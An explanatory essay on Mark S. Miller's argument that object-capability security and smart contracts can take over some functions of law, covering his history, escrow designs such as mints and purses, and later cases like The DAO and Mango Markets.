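# Mark S. Miller's argument that computer security is the future of law

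## What did Miller claim, and where did the idea come from?

In August 1997 the computer scientist Mark S. Miller gave a talk called "Computer Security as the Future of Law", and he has worked on the argument ever since. Law protects people from one another and makes their agreements binding, even when they have no particular reason to trust each other. Courts and police do much of this after the fact, by punishing a theft or ordering a defaulter to pay. Miller claims that secure software can take over part of both jobs, because a well-built program can make the theft or breach impossible or unprofitable in the first place.

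"Computer security" here covers both keeping intruders out of a machine and controlling what one piece of software may do to another when the people behind them have different interests.

### The 1997 talk

Miller spoke on Sunday 10 August 1997 at EXTRO 3, the third conference of the Extropy Institute, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. It was held at the Doubletree Hotel in San Jose, California. In *EXTRO conference on the future*, the institute's president, Max More (1997), announced a day on "Future Infrastructure", listed Miller first, and expected over 200 people. The programme also included two men who shaped Miller's argument. K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, was to give the keynote, and Nick Szabo, who originated the idea of smart contracts, was to sit on a panel about space societies.

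The podcast page Epicenter's *Agoric* links to a surviving video of the talk. Little written record of it remains from the time. Darren Reynolds (1997), who attended, posted his impressions that same night in *EXTRO-3* and mentioned Miller twice. He noted that the American legal system's attempt to prevent snooping had delayed the encryption of mobile phone calls, then credited Miller with the reminder that "technology is so often superior to the law". He also wrote of the "anonymity and strong security" that Miller had promised, and immediately worried that people whom nobody could identify might release small flying robots to shoot anyone they disliked. His post therefore records an objection from the first day, that security which protects honest people from interference also protects malicious people.

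Brian Fabien Crain, one of the podcast's hosts, later said the talk was about smart contracts and their legal and technical implications. The detailed reasoning is easier to attribute to later texts than to the talk. *The digital path*, a book chapter by Miller and Marc Stiegler from the early 2000s, is the fullest early written version of the argument. The account of how Miller arrived at it comes mostly from his own recollections in an interview with Crain and Sunny Aggarwal. Agoric, the company Miller co-founded, published the transcript.

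### Miller's work before and after

In 1977 Miller was working with Ted Nelson on Xanadu, a design for worldwide hypertext publishing, well before the web. Both men thought electronic publishing could either free people from censorship or become a tool for it, and they did not know how to ensure the better outcome. Then Miller read in a magazine column about public-key cryptography, which lets people send private messages and sign documents so that others can check the signature. He saw a way to protect people from censorship without depending on any government's restraint, and he called Nelson in the middle of the night to tell him that they could prevent the Ministry of Truth, the censor in George Orwell's *1984*.

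He published three papers with Drexler in 1988 on "agoric" computing, the use of markets inside software. He later designed E, a programming language for software that runs across many computers whose owners may not trust one another. American export controls on cryptography were still in force when E came out, so Miller's group distributed it from the United States without its cryptography, and a Canadian collaborator on the Caribbean island of Anguilla rebuilt the missing part and distributed the complete version from there. Since 2007 Miller has sat on the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and has worked to make a secure version of it possible. His company dates from 1994, when it was called Agorics; according to Agoric's *Founders of Web3*, he revived it in 2018 as Agoric to make smart contracts safer and easier to write.

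### Rights inside a program

All of this work after Xanadu shares one technical idea. Programmers often build software out of objects, each of which bundles data with operations that other objects can call. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps her accounts in such a program. A ledger object holds the sales and offers two operations, one to record a sale and one to report a month's total. She wants to try an add-on that charts monthly sales, written by a programmer she has never met.

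On an ordinary desktop computer, the add-on would typically run with all of the shopkeeper's permissions. It could delete her files or send her accounts to a competitor, and she would have to rely on the programmer's honesty and perhaps on being able to sue.

In Miller's kind of system, the add-on starts with no access to any object. To use one, it needs an object capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies the object and lets its holder use it. Code can get this reference only by creating the object itself or by receiving the reference from something that already holds it. The accounts program therefore creates a go-between object that holds a reference to the ledger and offers a single operation, "report the total for this month". The program then gives the add-on references to the go-between and to a blank area of the screen.

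The add-on can now draw its chart and do very little else. It cannot enter a false sale, because the go-between has no operation for that. It cannot pull the ledger out of the go-between, because encapsulation lets other software reach an object's internal data only through the operations the object offers. It cannot send the figures anywhere, because nobody gave it a reference to the network. The shopkeeper has followed the principle of least authority, under which a program should receive only the powers its task needs. She did not have to forbid anything, watch for violations, or find out who wrote the code.

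SES, Miller's secure subset of JavaScript, works this way. In the interview he describes running another person's code in the confidence that it "only gets the authority that I give it". He separates the worry about what other people's code can do from the worry about whether one's own code means what one thinks it means. JavaScript has traps of the second kind, such as its double equals sign, which silently converts values from one type to another before comparing them. Miller and his colleagues defined Jessie, a much smaller subset, to leave out the needless traps. Anyone who wants to write a binding agreement as a program has both worries.

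### From encapsulation to property

Miller says the step from programming to law came from a remark Drexler made before they wrote the 1988 papers. Miller was explaining the power of encapsulation, and Drexler replied that it was "like Hayek's explanation of the utility of property rights". Miller says this moment, more than any other, led to the agoric work.

The economist Friedrich Hayek asked how large numbers of people, each knowing almost nothing of the others' plans, avoid wrecking them. Part of his answer, as Miller retells it, is separate ownership. A farmer who alone decides what happens on her field can plan next year's crop without finding out what her neighbours intend. Programmers have the same difficulty. A large piece of software contains parts written by people who have never met, and if any part could alter any other part's data, no programmer could rely on their own part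 working. Encapsulation gives each part data that other parts can't directly alter, so its programmer can plan how it will work and other people can then combine it with their own parts. Bill Tulloh, one of Miller's co-authors, joked that "Friedrich Hayek was the first object-oriented programmer," a line that heads the *Smart Contracts* page on ERights, the E language's website.

Encapsulation corresponds to ownership, because it determines who may act on what. Passing a reference corresponds to transferring a right, because the receiver gains a new power. Miller calls the pair a core theory of rights. On the E website he describes capabilities as "bearer instruments for rights". Whoever holds a capability can use it, as with a banknote or a cinema ticket.

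The encapsulation familiar to most programmers protects against accidents but not against a determined attacker. Miller grants that this is often good enough inside a company, which chooses whom to admit and has other ways to deal with people who abuse the system. Strangers on an open network have no such control over one another, so the boundaries between their programs must themselves stop attacks. I think "security" in Miller's title most naturally refers to this stronger protection.

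 Object capabilities turn a convention among colleagues into a barrier against deliberate interference, and so do a job that would otherwise fall to sanctions.

Transfer fits the analogy less well. A seller who hands over a book no longer has it, while an object that passes on a reference keeps its own copy. Miller concedes on his E website that bare capabilities lack exclusive transfer and give a third party no way to check what is on offer. To fix this, he adds a layer called the electronic right, or eright. An eright is a transferable right in the form of a digital record, and a third party can check its issuer and value. The issuer keeps the record of who holds a given kind of eright, so tradable property in software needs a trusted record-keeper, much as land does.

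On the ERights page, Miller explains why rights in software should have the benefits of rights in law by comparing them to chess, which remains the same game when the players swap wooden pieces for aluminium ones. Markets emerge from property and contract as the rules of a game, so their virtues should survive a move into software, if the software is properly secured. The comparison works best for things that exist only as records. Unlike a chess move, an electronic title to a house can be made meaningless by something outside the system, such as a family that refuses to leave.

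### Szabo and the smart contract

Miller took the idea of property from Drexler and Hayek and the idea of contract largely from Szabo, whose vision he describes as "of tremendous influence on me" during the 1990s. A smart contract is an agreement written as a program that, when run, enforces its terms or makes breaking them more expensive. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, published the same year as Miller's talk, Szabo (1997) pointed out that engineers can build many contractual clauses, such as collateral, into hardware and software to make breach expensive for whoever commits it.

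Nick Szabo's example of a primitive ancestor of the smart contract is the vending machine. Miller and Stiegler use the same example and explain that the machine needs no court because it holds both the drink and the money before it releases either. If it dispensed the drink before taking payment, somebody would have to pursue customers who didn't pay.

Szabo had started by asking what security is for, and answered that formal relationships such as contracts provide the blueprint for it, whereas Miller had started from secure programming and found that it resembled property. The two soon influenced each other. *Proplets* (Szabo, 2001), a design for devices that recognise their owners and control physical objects on their behalf, lists Miller's talk first among its references. Szabo argues there that law embodies long-evolved knowledge about which actions to allow and who should win a dispute.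 Because nobody could reinvent that knowledge from scratch, he argues, designers of electronic commerce should build property, contract and tort law (the law of wrongful harm) into the technology. Szabo returned to the slogan in *towards digital and private common law*, a 2007 post on his blog Unenumerated, but qualified it with the phrase "with perhaps some utopian exaggeration".

### "The rule of law and not of men"

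*The digital path*, a chapter by Miller and Stiegler, is about poverty. The economist Hernando de Soto and his associates had valued informally owned buildings in the Third World at $9.3 trillion. The owners could hardly borrow against them, because no distant bank could rely on getting the building if the borrower defaulted. Miller and Stiegler proposed that smart contracts and title registries on the internet could supply the missing trust. The chapter closes with the boldest statement of the idea, that the resulting order could realise "the rule of law and not of men" more literally than anything the classical liberals could have conceived.

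The ideal they describe is a simple, neutral set of rules, impartially enforced, under which people can cooperate without becoming vulnerable to one another. Contract law partly achieves this, since it can make almost any mutually acceptable arrangement binding. But people administer contract law, so the parties depend on a judge to be honest and to interpret the agreement well. A smart contract is a program that carries out its own rules. The parties still have to trust the contract host, the computer or network that runs the program, but they depend "only" on "the honesty, not the judgment or skill" of competing hosts.

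That claim is narrower than the phrase suggests, because people still have a role, though a smaller one. Their judgment is needed earlier, when somebody drafts the program. Miller and Stiegler expected most people to choose a ready-made contract and fill in the blanks, which would leave much of that judgment to the specialists who write the templates.

The claim also depends on several assumptions. Each party must be able to trust its own computer, which Miller and Stiegler call "a dangerous assumption, but we cannot proceed without it". They also assume that people can't trust someone else's computer more than they trust its owner. The host must be able to run programs for strangers side by side, even though it neither trusts nor understands those programs. This is the same problem the shopkeeper has with the add-on, and it is why the scheme relies on object capabilities. The parties must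 be able to express their agreement in code. For anything physical, the people on the spot must honour the electronic record, because the internet can carry information but not force.

The arrangement also depends on honest hosts, because a dishonest one could keep the assets in its care. Miller and Stiegler relied mainly on reputation and competition among many hosts in rival jurisdictions, so that a host that went bad would lose business. Szabo put more weight on internal controls, which can make an institution more trustworthy than any of the people in it. For example, many computers can repeat the same work and check one another's results. The chapter mentions such a scheme as something to add later, in which five hosts out of seven would have to agree on an outcome. Miller admits in the Agoric interview that he did not grasp the power of Szabo's approach until he saw how the blockchains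 Bitcoin and Ethereum worked. He and Stiegler had called the digital path untested and expected it to meet more problems than they could anticipate.

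## How can a program enforce an agreement without a court?

Szabo's vending machine can work without a court because it holds the assets in escrow, beyond both parties' reach until the agreed conditions for releasing them are met. The coin stays in the machine if the customer walks away, and the machine returns it if the drink gets stuck. Miller and Stiegler call this an "inescapable arrangement" and say it takes the place of enforcement.

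The vending machine belongs to the drinks company and sells only drinks. Two strangers who want to use a program to swap shares for money need a form of money that the program can hold and a computer that neither of them controls.

### Money made of objects

Every new kind of agreement between people who distrust each other seemed to need its own cryptographic protocol, and designing one takes experts a long time. In *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000), Miller, Morningstar and Frantz proposed that people write contracts with object capabilities and let the E system supply the cryptography automatically. They compared this to designing a chip out of logic gates without having to think about the analogue circuit underneath.

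Their money uses two kinds of object. A mint creates money in one currency, and a purse holds some of it. *Abstract Data Types in Object-Capability Systems*, a paper Miller co-wrote with Noble, Drossopoulou and others, describes the original design. Whoever holds a reference to the mint can make a purse containing any amount, so the issuer must guard that reference closely. Customers hold only purses. A purse can report its balance, "sprout" a new empty purse in the same currency, and take a deposit from another purse.

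Suppose Alice has $100 at a bank and wants to pay Bob $10. Her program uses her main purse to create an empty one and moves $10 into it, leaving $90 in the main purse. She then sends Bob a reference to the small purse. Bob can't yet be sure he has been paid, because the object Alice sent may not be a real purse. Even if it is, she may have kept a reference to it and could still empty it. So he uses his own purse, which he already trusts, to take a deposit of $10 from the one she sent. If that succeeds, the money is in a purse that only he controls.

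The deposit is the hard part to program. Bob's purse has to lower the balance of Alice's purse, but encapsulation stops one object from changing another's data. If every purse had a public operation for reducing its balance, anyone who received a reference to a purse could empty it. The E design solves this with a sealer and an unsealer that belong to the mint. The sealer puts an object in a box that only the matching unsealer can open. Anyone with a reference to a purse can get its operation for reducing the balance, but only inside a sealed box. Bob's purse can use the unsealer, so it opens the box and runs the operation to lower Alice's balance by $10.

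Alice can't forge money in this system. She can write an object that reports a balance of a million dollars, but she can't use the bank's sealer, so the object will provide nothing that Bob's purse can open, and the deposit will fail. She can't overdraw either. The operation that reduces a balance rejects any amount larger than the balance, and Bob's purse adds the money only after that operation has succeeded. The code also rejects negative amounts. Without that check, anyone Bob had given access to his purse to make payments could steal $50 from it by depositing minus $50. Deposits therefore move money without changing the total, which grows only when somebody uses the mint.

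In 2013 Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh rewrote the mint in 20 lines in *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, replacing the sealed boxes with a private table of genuine purses. Purses make transfers exclusive, which bare references cannot do, because people can freely copy references to a purse but each dollar inside can leave only once. Purses also make the money interchangeable, since a ten-dollar payment can use any ten dollars, whereas a reference points to one particular object.

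The programming language makes references unforgeable inside one computer but can't do so across an open network, so Miller and his co-authors identify each remote object by a long random string that nobody could guess. A thief who learned the string for Alice's purse could spend her money. Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint*, part of a current software library, keeps the basic design and gives purses the same operations. Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* works out an alternative for programs that communicate only by messages that arrive later.

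### Exchanging $500 for ten shares

With purses alone, Alice still has to pay first and hope that Bob delivers. Miller and Stiegler remove that risk with a contract that works like a board game. The players agree on the rules in advance, and a program accepts only legal moves. For example, if Alice is trading $500 for Bob's ten shares, the program accepts only those amounts.

| State | Where the $500 is | Where the shares are | Legal moves |
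|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alice | Bob | Bob places the shares (to B), or Alice places the money (to C) |
| B | Alice | Board | Bob takes the shares back (to A), or Alice places the money (to D) |
| C | Board | Bob | Alice takes the money back (to A), or Bob places the shares (to D) |
| D | Board | Board | Alice takes the money back (to B), Bob takes the shares back (to C), or Bob takes the money (to E) |
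| E | Bob | Board | Alice takes the shares (to F) |
| F | Bob | Alice | None |

Until Bob takes the money, both players can change their minds. Taking it is an irreversible step from D to E, after which the only legal move is for Alice to collect the shares.

Neither player can end up with both assets. To get both, Bob would have to take the money and then the shares, but once he has the money, only Alice can take the shares. Alice would have to take the shares while she still had her $500, but she can't take them until Bob has been paid. If Bob loses interest while the game is in state D, Alice can withdraw her money. If Alice disappears while it is in state E, the shares stay on the board for her.

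Five parties take part: Alice, Bob, an issuer that records who owns the dollars, another that records who owns the shares, and the contract host that runs the game. When Alice places her $500, the dollar issuer transfers it from her purse to the host and records the host as its owner. An honest host treats the money as a piece on the board and releases it only as the rules allow.

Alice and Bob must both trust the dollar issuer and the share issuer to keep honest records, and the host to run their program faithfully. They don't have to trust each other or even know each other's names. The issuers and the host don't need to know about one another, or about Alice and Bob, beforehand. The host doesn't need to understand the contract either, which is why Miller and Stiegler call the arrangement "oblivious escrow".

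Alice also needs to know that she is joining the game she agreed to. In the JavaScript version by Miller and colleagues, Bob sends the contract's code to the host and gets back a single-use token for each side. He passes one to Alice, along with a copy of the code and a note of which side she will play. To check what Bob gave her, she sends all three to the host, which rejects her request if her copy differs from the code it is about to run or if the token belongs to the other side.

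### An option that Alice can sell

The share swap can finish in seconds, but a loan or mortgage lasts for years. Miller and Stiegler use a simpler example, the covered call option, to show how a program can handle an agreement over time. The option gives Alice the right, but not the duty, to buy an asset at a fixed price before a deadline. It is "covered" because the seller puts the asset in escrow at the start.

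Say Bob places his ten shares on the board and agrees that Alice may buy them for $500 until 30 June. Neither of them can remove the shares while the option is open, so Bob can't sell them to anyone else. If Alice puts exactly $500 on the board before the deadline, she has irrevocably bought the shares, and all that remains is for her to collect them and for Bob to collect the money. If the deadline passes first, Bob can take his shares back.

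By the start of June the shares are trading at $65 each. Alice could pay $500 for shares worth $650, so her place in the game is worth at least $150. The contract has created a new piece of property, although the host does not detect it.

Alice would rather have cash now than keep her option, and a man called Fred would like to buy it. To make the option tradable, the host that runs it also issues the right to act as its holder. This is an electronic right like the dollars and the shares, so it can be traded through another contract. Alice and Fred set up an ordinary exchange of Fred's $160 for Alice's right on a second host. When Alice puts her right into the exchange, the first host cancels her access and issues new access to the second host. If the sale goes through, Fred receives the right in the same way, and Alice can no longer use it.

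Fred doesn't trust Alice, and the first host can't tell him what the option is worth because it doesn't understand the contract. But he trusts that host to report accurately what it is running. With Alice's permission, he gets the contract's code, the current state of the board and a description of the assets in escrow from the host. He can confirm that the board holds ten shares from an issuer he recognises, that the price is $500 and that the deadline is 30 June. Alice can explain the code, and he can check her explanation against it. If he can't read code, he can ask somebody he trusts, as he might ask a lawyer about a paper contract.

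Miller and Stiegler concede that a very unusual contract may take Fred more effort to understand than it is worth to him, so sellers have a reason to use standard ones. Agoric's *Covered Call Contract*, a ready-made program for the company's platform, follows the same pattern. The option is itself an asset, and another person can find out what they would get by exercising it.

Miller says in the interview that Agoric published that contracts manipulate electronic rights, and that contracts that unfold over time also create new ones. Fred could auction his option or write another option on it.

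The drawback of escrow is that Bob can't use his shares for anything else while they are on the board. Miller and Stiegler didn't expect escrow to become the most common arrangement. Online businesses already relied more on reputation and credit, which tie up less money. They chose escrow because it is easier to explain and build, and because it works for people who have no reputation yet.

### When the code is wrong

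All of this assumes that Alice's computer is secure, because the scheme can't distinguish her moves from those of a virus on her machine. If the virus offers $500 of her money for one worthless share, the issuer and the host will carry out the trade correctly, and no contract on the host can fix this.

The program's rules also have to match what the players intend. The exchange above fixed the amounts in advance, but in Miller and Stiegler's original version the players bargain by placing whatever amounts they like. Under those rules, Bob can put down ten shares and wait for Alice's $500. He can then withdraw the ten, put down one, and take the money before she reacts. Every move is legal, and Alice has paid $500 for one share. Fixing the amounts in advance prevents this.

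Miller and his co-authors had to avoid a similar trap in their 42-line escrow program, which swaps $10 for seven shares. Either player can cancel while waiting for the other, and the program acts on whichever signal arrives first, either that both assets are in escrow or that someone has cancelled. If they had connected Alice's cancellation channel directly, she could have sent "success" through it and possibly received the shares without paying. They added a small function that turns anything she sends through that channel into a refusal.

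Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller (2015), in *Swapsies on the Internet*, tried to specify exactly what an escrow program can guarantee. The program needs a purse to hold the money, but it has no prior connection with the issuer, so it has to create one from the buyer's or seller's purse. In a simple version of the program, a dishonest seller can supply a fake purse that creates another fake. When the program tries to move the buyer's payment into the second fake, that fake takes everything in the buyer's purse and reports that the deposit failed.

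The improved program first deposits zero dollars back and forth between the purses. A genuine purse accepts a deposit only from another genuine purse it can trade with, so each successful deposit is evidence about the other purse. An honest player whose own purses are genuine can then rely on the program's report. If it reports success, the swap has happened. If it reports failure, the swap hasn't happened, and the honest player's purses face no more risk than before.

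But the program can't guarantee that everyone was honest, because two fake purses can each confirm that the other is genuine. Drossopoulou and colleagues concluded that no escrow program could guarantee this, which surprised them because Miller had helped create the original escrow program. Their proof by hand that about thirty lines of code met the specification took 16 pages.

Object capabilities limit what a hostile program can reach, but they don't make a badly written contract safe. *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) makes this point and presents a logic for proving what can happen when trusted code calls unknown code. It includes an example whose proof has been checked by computer. Such a proof shows that a program matches its specification, but Alice and Bob still have to make sure that the specification matches their bargain.

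### A host made of many computers

The host is the other weak point, because the assets on the board could be worth more to it than its reputation.

A blockchain replaces the single host with a network of computers that run the same contract on the same moves and compare their results. An operator who changed her copy to award herself the $500 would get a result that the others rejected. To steal the money, she would need enough of the other operators to join her. Miller describes this as building a computer "out of agreement" instead of hardware. Crain told him that a blockchain is itself the third party, in decentralised form, although people often say that it removes the third party.

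Miller and Stiegler's five-of-seven scheme had come close to this idea, but Miller was slow to see its full importance because he thought of decentralisation on the model of the web, where people run their own systems and almost nothing requires everyone's agreement. He expected many currencies and hosts to compete, as Hayek had proposed for private money, and customers to leave any that failed. A blockchain instead follows Szabo's approach of strengthening a single institution, by making its members agree on every result.

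For years Miller treated the two approaches as alternatives. Then Jorge Lopez, who had studied both blockchains and Miller's old papers, showed him that they could be used together at different layers. A blockchain can serve as one unusually trustworthy computer in a larger network of ordinary ones.

Miller still thinks that most contracts should run locally, on hosts that the parties choose. Money and global prediction markets, where people bet on future events, need to be credible to people all over the world who have never negotiated with one another. Alice and Bob's trade has to be credible only to them and perhaps later to Fred. It can run faster on a local host, without making its terms public. They can trade local tokens that stand for money on a public blockchain, which needs to record only the net result of many such trades. But they have to trust their local host with whatever is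 in escrow, as in the original scheme.

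## How much of law can software replace?

The dollars and shares that Alice and Bob traded exist only as records, so changing the record changes the owner. But courts and police also evict people, interpret vague promises, and protect people who never signed anything. Miller and his co-authors foresaw several of the problems this poses for software, and some of their answers work better than others.

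### Nobody can evict a family by editing a record

Governments tried to register the homes of the poor long before anyone proposed doing it with smart contracts. In Miller and Stiegler's retelling of Hernando de Soto's history, officials surveyed informal neighbourhoods, asked residents who owned what, and entered the answers in a formal register. But each village already had its own largely unwritten property rules, and the registers did not record them. People went on trading as before, nobody updated the entries, and the registers soon became irrelevant.

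De Soto's own programme in Peru did better because it worked local rules into national law. Over four years it helped a quarter of a million people formalise assets and brought the government $2.1 billion in new tax revenue. It was also slow and expensive, and bureaucrats and lawyers fought it.

Miller and Stiegler hoped to avoid that struggle. A villager could register a house with a famous foreign institution, such as Citibank in New York, and write the village's own rules into the smart contract. The bank wouldn't have to understand those rules, just as the host of Alice's option didn't have to understand the option. A distant lender could then accept the house as security for a loan.

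But if the borrower defaults, the program can only change an entry in New York. Miller and Stiegler imagine a man whose late father, Sam, borrowed against the family home. A stranger calls and tells the son to leave because Sam owed money to a bank the son has never heard of. The son has no reason to believe the caller. His neighbours could evict him, but they know him and are unlikely to side with a bank they don't know.

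The chapter proposes that rating agencies publish how reliably each village has honoured past transfers of title, much as they now rate bonds, so that villages have a reason to protect their records. It also proposes title insurance, which would give lenders stronger protection, but an insurer needs far more capital to start than a rating agency, which risks only its reputation. Miller and Stiegler admit that ratings would be "far too weak" to turn a community against one of its own members, so they borrow Szabo's idea of a video contract. The lender films Sam explaining in his own words which rights he is giving up and stores the recording with the title, because neighbours who would dismiss a cryptographic record might believe Sam.

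These remedies could persuade a village to carry out an eviction, but people still have to do it. A village that thinks the loan was unfair can refuse, and its lower rating then makes borrowing harder for every other household. The video is also weaker evidence now that convincing fakes are easy to make. Miller and Stiegler suggest time-stamping as a defence, but a time-stamp shows only that a recording existed before the dispute, not that the man in it is Sam.

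Later land registries that use blockchains have not really tested the scheme. By 2017 Georgia's government was time-stamping land titles on Bitcoin's blockchain, which makes later tampering easy to detect. But Georgia's police and courts enforce the titles in its registry, so we can't learn from it whether a village would give up a house because of an entry in New York.

### Payment after thirty days of silence

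Many agreements also depend on judgement. In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017), the lawyer Max Raskin gives the example of a customer who commissions a painting and promises to pay if reasonably satisfied with it. He adds that American courts often forgive small departures from a contract's terms, whereas a program can allow only those that the parties foresaw and wrote into it.

Miller's answer is the split contract, which is written partly in code and partly in prose. The program handles ordinary cases, and a human arbiter reads the prose if there is a dispute. Miller had seen this work on AMIX, the American Information Exchange, an online market designed in the 1980s where people bought and sold answers to questions. Miller and Stiegler call AMIX the first smart contracting system.

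Miller tells the story of one early user, Barbara, in *Gaming the Future* (2022), a book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. Barbara wanted a consultant to find out whether building a shared office in Palo Alto made sense, and she described what would count as a satisfactory answer. The buyer and seller in such a deal also agreed on an arbitrator. They settled how much the seller would earn for taking the job, delivering a document and having it accepted, and the money went into escrow.

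If the consultant delivered his document and Barbara did nothing for thirty days, the program paid him in full. To stop the payment, she had to state that the document didn't meet her terms. The arbitrators would then decide, but they could change only the amount that depended on her acceptance.

With a paper contract, Barbara could have kept a good report and refused to pay, leaving the consultant to start a lawsuit that might cost more than his fee. On AMIX, the payment went through unless the buyer objected, so a dishonest buyer had to make a specific false claim and defend it. Both sides also had a reason to avoid arbitration, because it cost money and nobody could be sure of the result. If they could have predicted the arbitrators' decision, they could have written it into the program.

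I think this reply largely succeeds, because it no longer requires code to express the whole agreement. Miller and Stiegler accept that, from a lawyer's point of view, the prose is the "real" contract and the program is a cheaper approximation for cases that nobody disputes. But the parties again depend on somebody's judgement and skill, which the chapter's closing claim about "the rule of law and not of men" implied they would avoid. The arbitrators can also award only what is in escrow, so if Barbara had built the office on bad advice and lost a fortune, she would have needed a court to recover it.

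### Governments can lean on the host

The well-known institutions that strangers trust to hold their assets are also easy for governments to find. Miller and Stiegler argue that the modern regulatory state became possible partly because business was concentrated in banks and similar institutions, which gave officials far fewer places to monitor. A villager who moves her title to New York may escape a corrupt local official, but she becomes subject to a government she can't vote for.

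Their main reply is again that hosts in rival jurisdictions compete, and customers can leave a country whose government starts to interfere. For greater protection, they would add the five-of-seven vote, and the issuers of the assets would honour only its result.

A government that controlled two of the seven couldn't change the outcome, since the other five could still agree. It would need five to impose a false result, but only three to block any result, which would leave the assets in escrow. The issuers are vulnerable too, so Miller and Stiegler suggest making each issuer a similar group. They warn that all this would be hard to build.

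The reply is strongest for assets that exist only inside such a network, as Bitcoin's survival suggests. It is weaker for dollars, which depend on American banks, and weakest for houses, which can't move to another country. *Gaming the Future* acknowledges part of this. Governments have mostly left cryptocurrencies running and regulated the businesses that exchange them for ordinary money.

Miller and Stiegler ask whether a network of smart contracts could "treat regulation as damage and route around it". Such a network would help a trader protect her savings from government confiscation, but it would also help a swindler keep stolen savings that the government wants to return to his victims.

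### The program can permit the theft

In 2016 investors put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. A member could move their share into a separate fund, but the program sent the ether before it reduced the member's balance. That June, an attacker wrote a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another. The balance hadn't yet changed, so the program paid again. About 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, left the fund this way. Miller's purses avoid this flaw because they reduce the payer's balance before they add money to the recipient's.

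The attacker had to wait several weeks before spending the ether. In July most of Ethereum's users and operators adopted a software change that moved it to a contract from which the investors could recover it. A minority rejected the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

The investors got their money back because the people running the host decided that the program's result was unacceptable. They made that decision without a judge or an agreed procedure. Miller and Stiegler had written that the parties to a smart contract would depend only on the host's honesty, but these investors also depended on its operators' judgement.

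The dispute over the theft from Mango Markets went to court. Mango was an exchange run by smart contracts, where people could borrow cryptocurrency against their other holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's own token. He then used his inflated holdings as collateral to withdraw about $110 million that belonged to other users. He called this a legal trading strategy. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, he later returned $67 million in a settlement with the organisation behind the exchange.

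A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, which is fraud committed by electronic communication. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had told Mango anything false. The exchange had no terms of service, and its program had measured the collateral's market value itself. The judge set aside the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, so the government could still retry him on those charges.

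Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, the latest reported step in the case. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their brief of 22 December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" on Mango's website implies an intention to repay, and that its user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also point out that people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's withdrawals.

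Eisenberg's partial victory doesn't mean that everything code permits is lawful. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed his trades on other exchanges separately, by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's program allowed.

Two later cases show how much the outcome depends on the charge. In November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had taken about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum in 12 seconds. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that she found no false statement that could support a fraud conviction and compared the case to Eisenberg's. She also said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't charged them under.

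A month earlier, a jury had taken about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of stealing more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Prosecutors said he had exploited bugs in its smart contracts. The main charge was computer fraud. His lawyer told the jury that the exchange had suffered no damage, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*, but the jury evidently rejected that argument.

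Miller and his co-authors expect such failures to become rarer. *Gaming the Future* compares early smart contracts to the ugly newsletters people made when they first had desktop publishing software. Good templates eventually improved the newsletters, and the authors expect contract templates to become more reliable as more people use them. The comparison works for honest mistakes but not for theft, since a thief who finds a flaw in a popular contract can rob everyone who uses it. Host operators still step in when contracts fail. DL News notes that another blockchain, Gnosis Chain, changed its software to recover $9 million after a hack.

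### People the contract leaves out

Szabo's 2007 remark about utopian exaggeration came in a discussion of private law only, which people usually enforce by suing one another. He thought code could add to contract, property and tort law, and replace them "where appropriate". He called its operation peaceful and predictable, but also "at times naive, adhesive, strict, and harsh".

Raskin places smart contracts more firmly inside existing law. He regards them as a form of self-help that the parties arrange in advance. Self-help is the legal term for protecting one's rights without going to court, as a landowner does by building a wall. His main example is the starter interrupter, a device that lets a lender stop a borrower's car from starting after a missed payment. Lenders had installed it in an estimated two million cars. Industry guidelines prohibit using it to stop a car that is already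 running, and borrowers can get codes to override it in an emergency.

Raskin calls a smart contract "weak" if a court can easily alter it and "strong" if altering it would cost too much to be worthwhile. Suppose a legislature gives borrowers 90 days instead of 30 before they lose a car. The lender can update a weak contract, but a strong one will still disable the car after 30 days. A court can award the borrower compensation afterward, or the government can ban strong contracts in advance.

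The state can also punish the people behind a machine. In the nineteenth century the British bookseller Richard Carlile sold banned books through a clockwork dispenser, hoping the Crown couldn't prove who had sold them. The Crown convicted both him and his employee.

Raskin wants courts and legislatures to leave most smart contracts alone. He reasons that if a contract runs as agreed but breaks the law, the parties still get what they bargained for "by definition", and any harm is to society's rules. This argument is persuasive only if both parties agreed freely. Miller and his co-authors apply the same condition, since they judge institutions by whether they support voluntary cooperation.

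A program can't check that condition. If a robber forces Alice at gunpoint to send him her money, the issuer receives the same instruction as it would for a gift. *Gaming the Future* warns that public blockchains make this danger worse, because criminals can use them to identify rich people to kidnap. It recommends cryptography that hides transactions while still letting the network verify them. That would make victims harder to find but wouldn't get Alice's money back.

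Unequal bargaining power is harder to define than a threat. A borrower who needs a car to get to work may accept a starter interrupter because every lender she can find insists on one. The program can't distinguish a hard bargain from an abusive one, but a court can refuse to enforce terms it considers grossly unfair. Raskin accepts that the state may sometimes have to do this for smart contracts.

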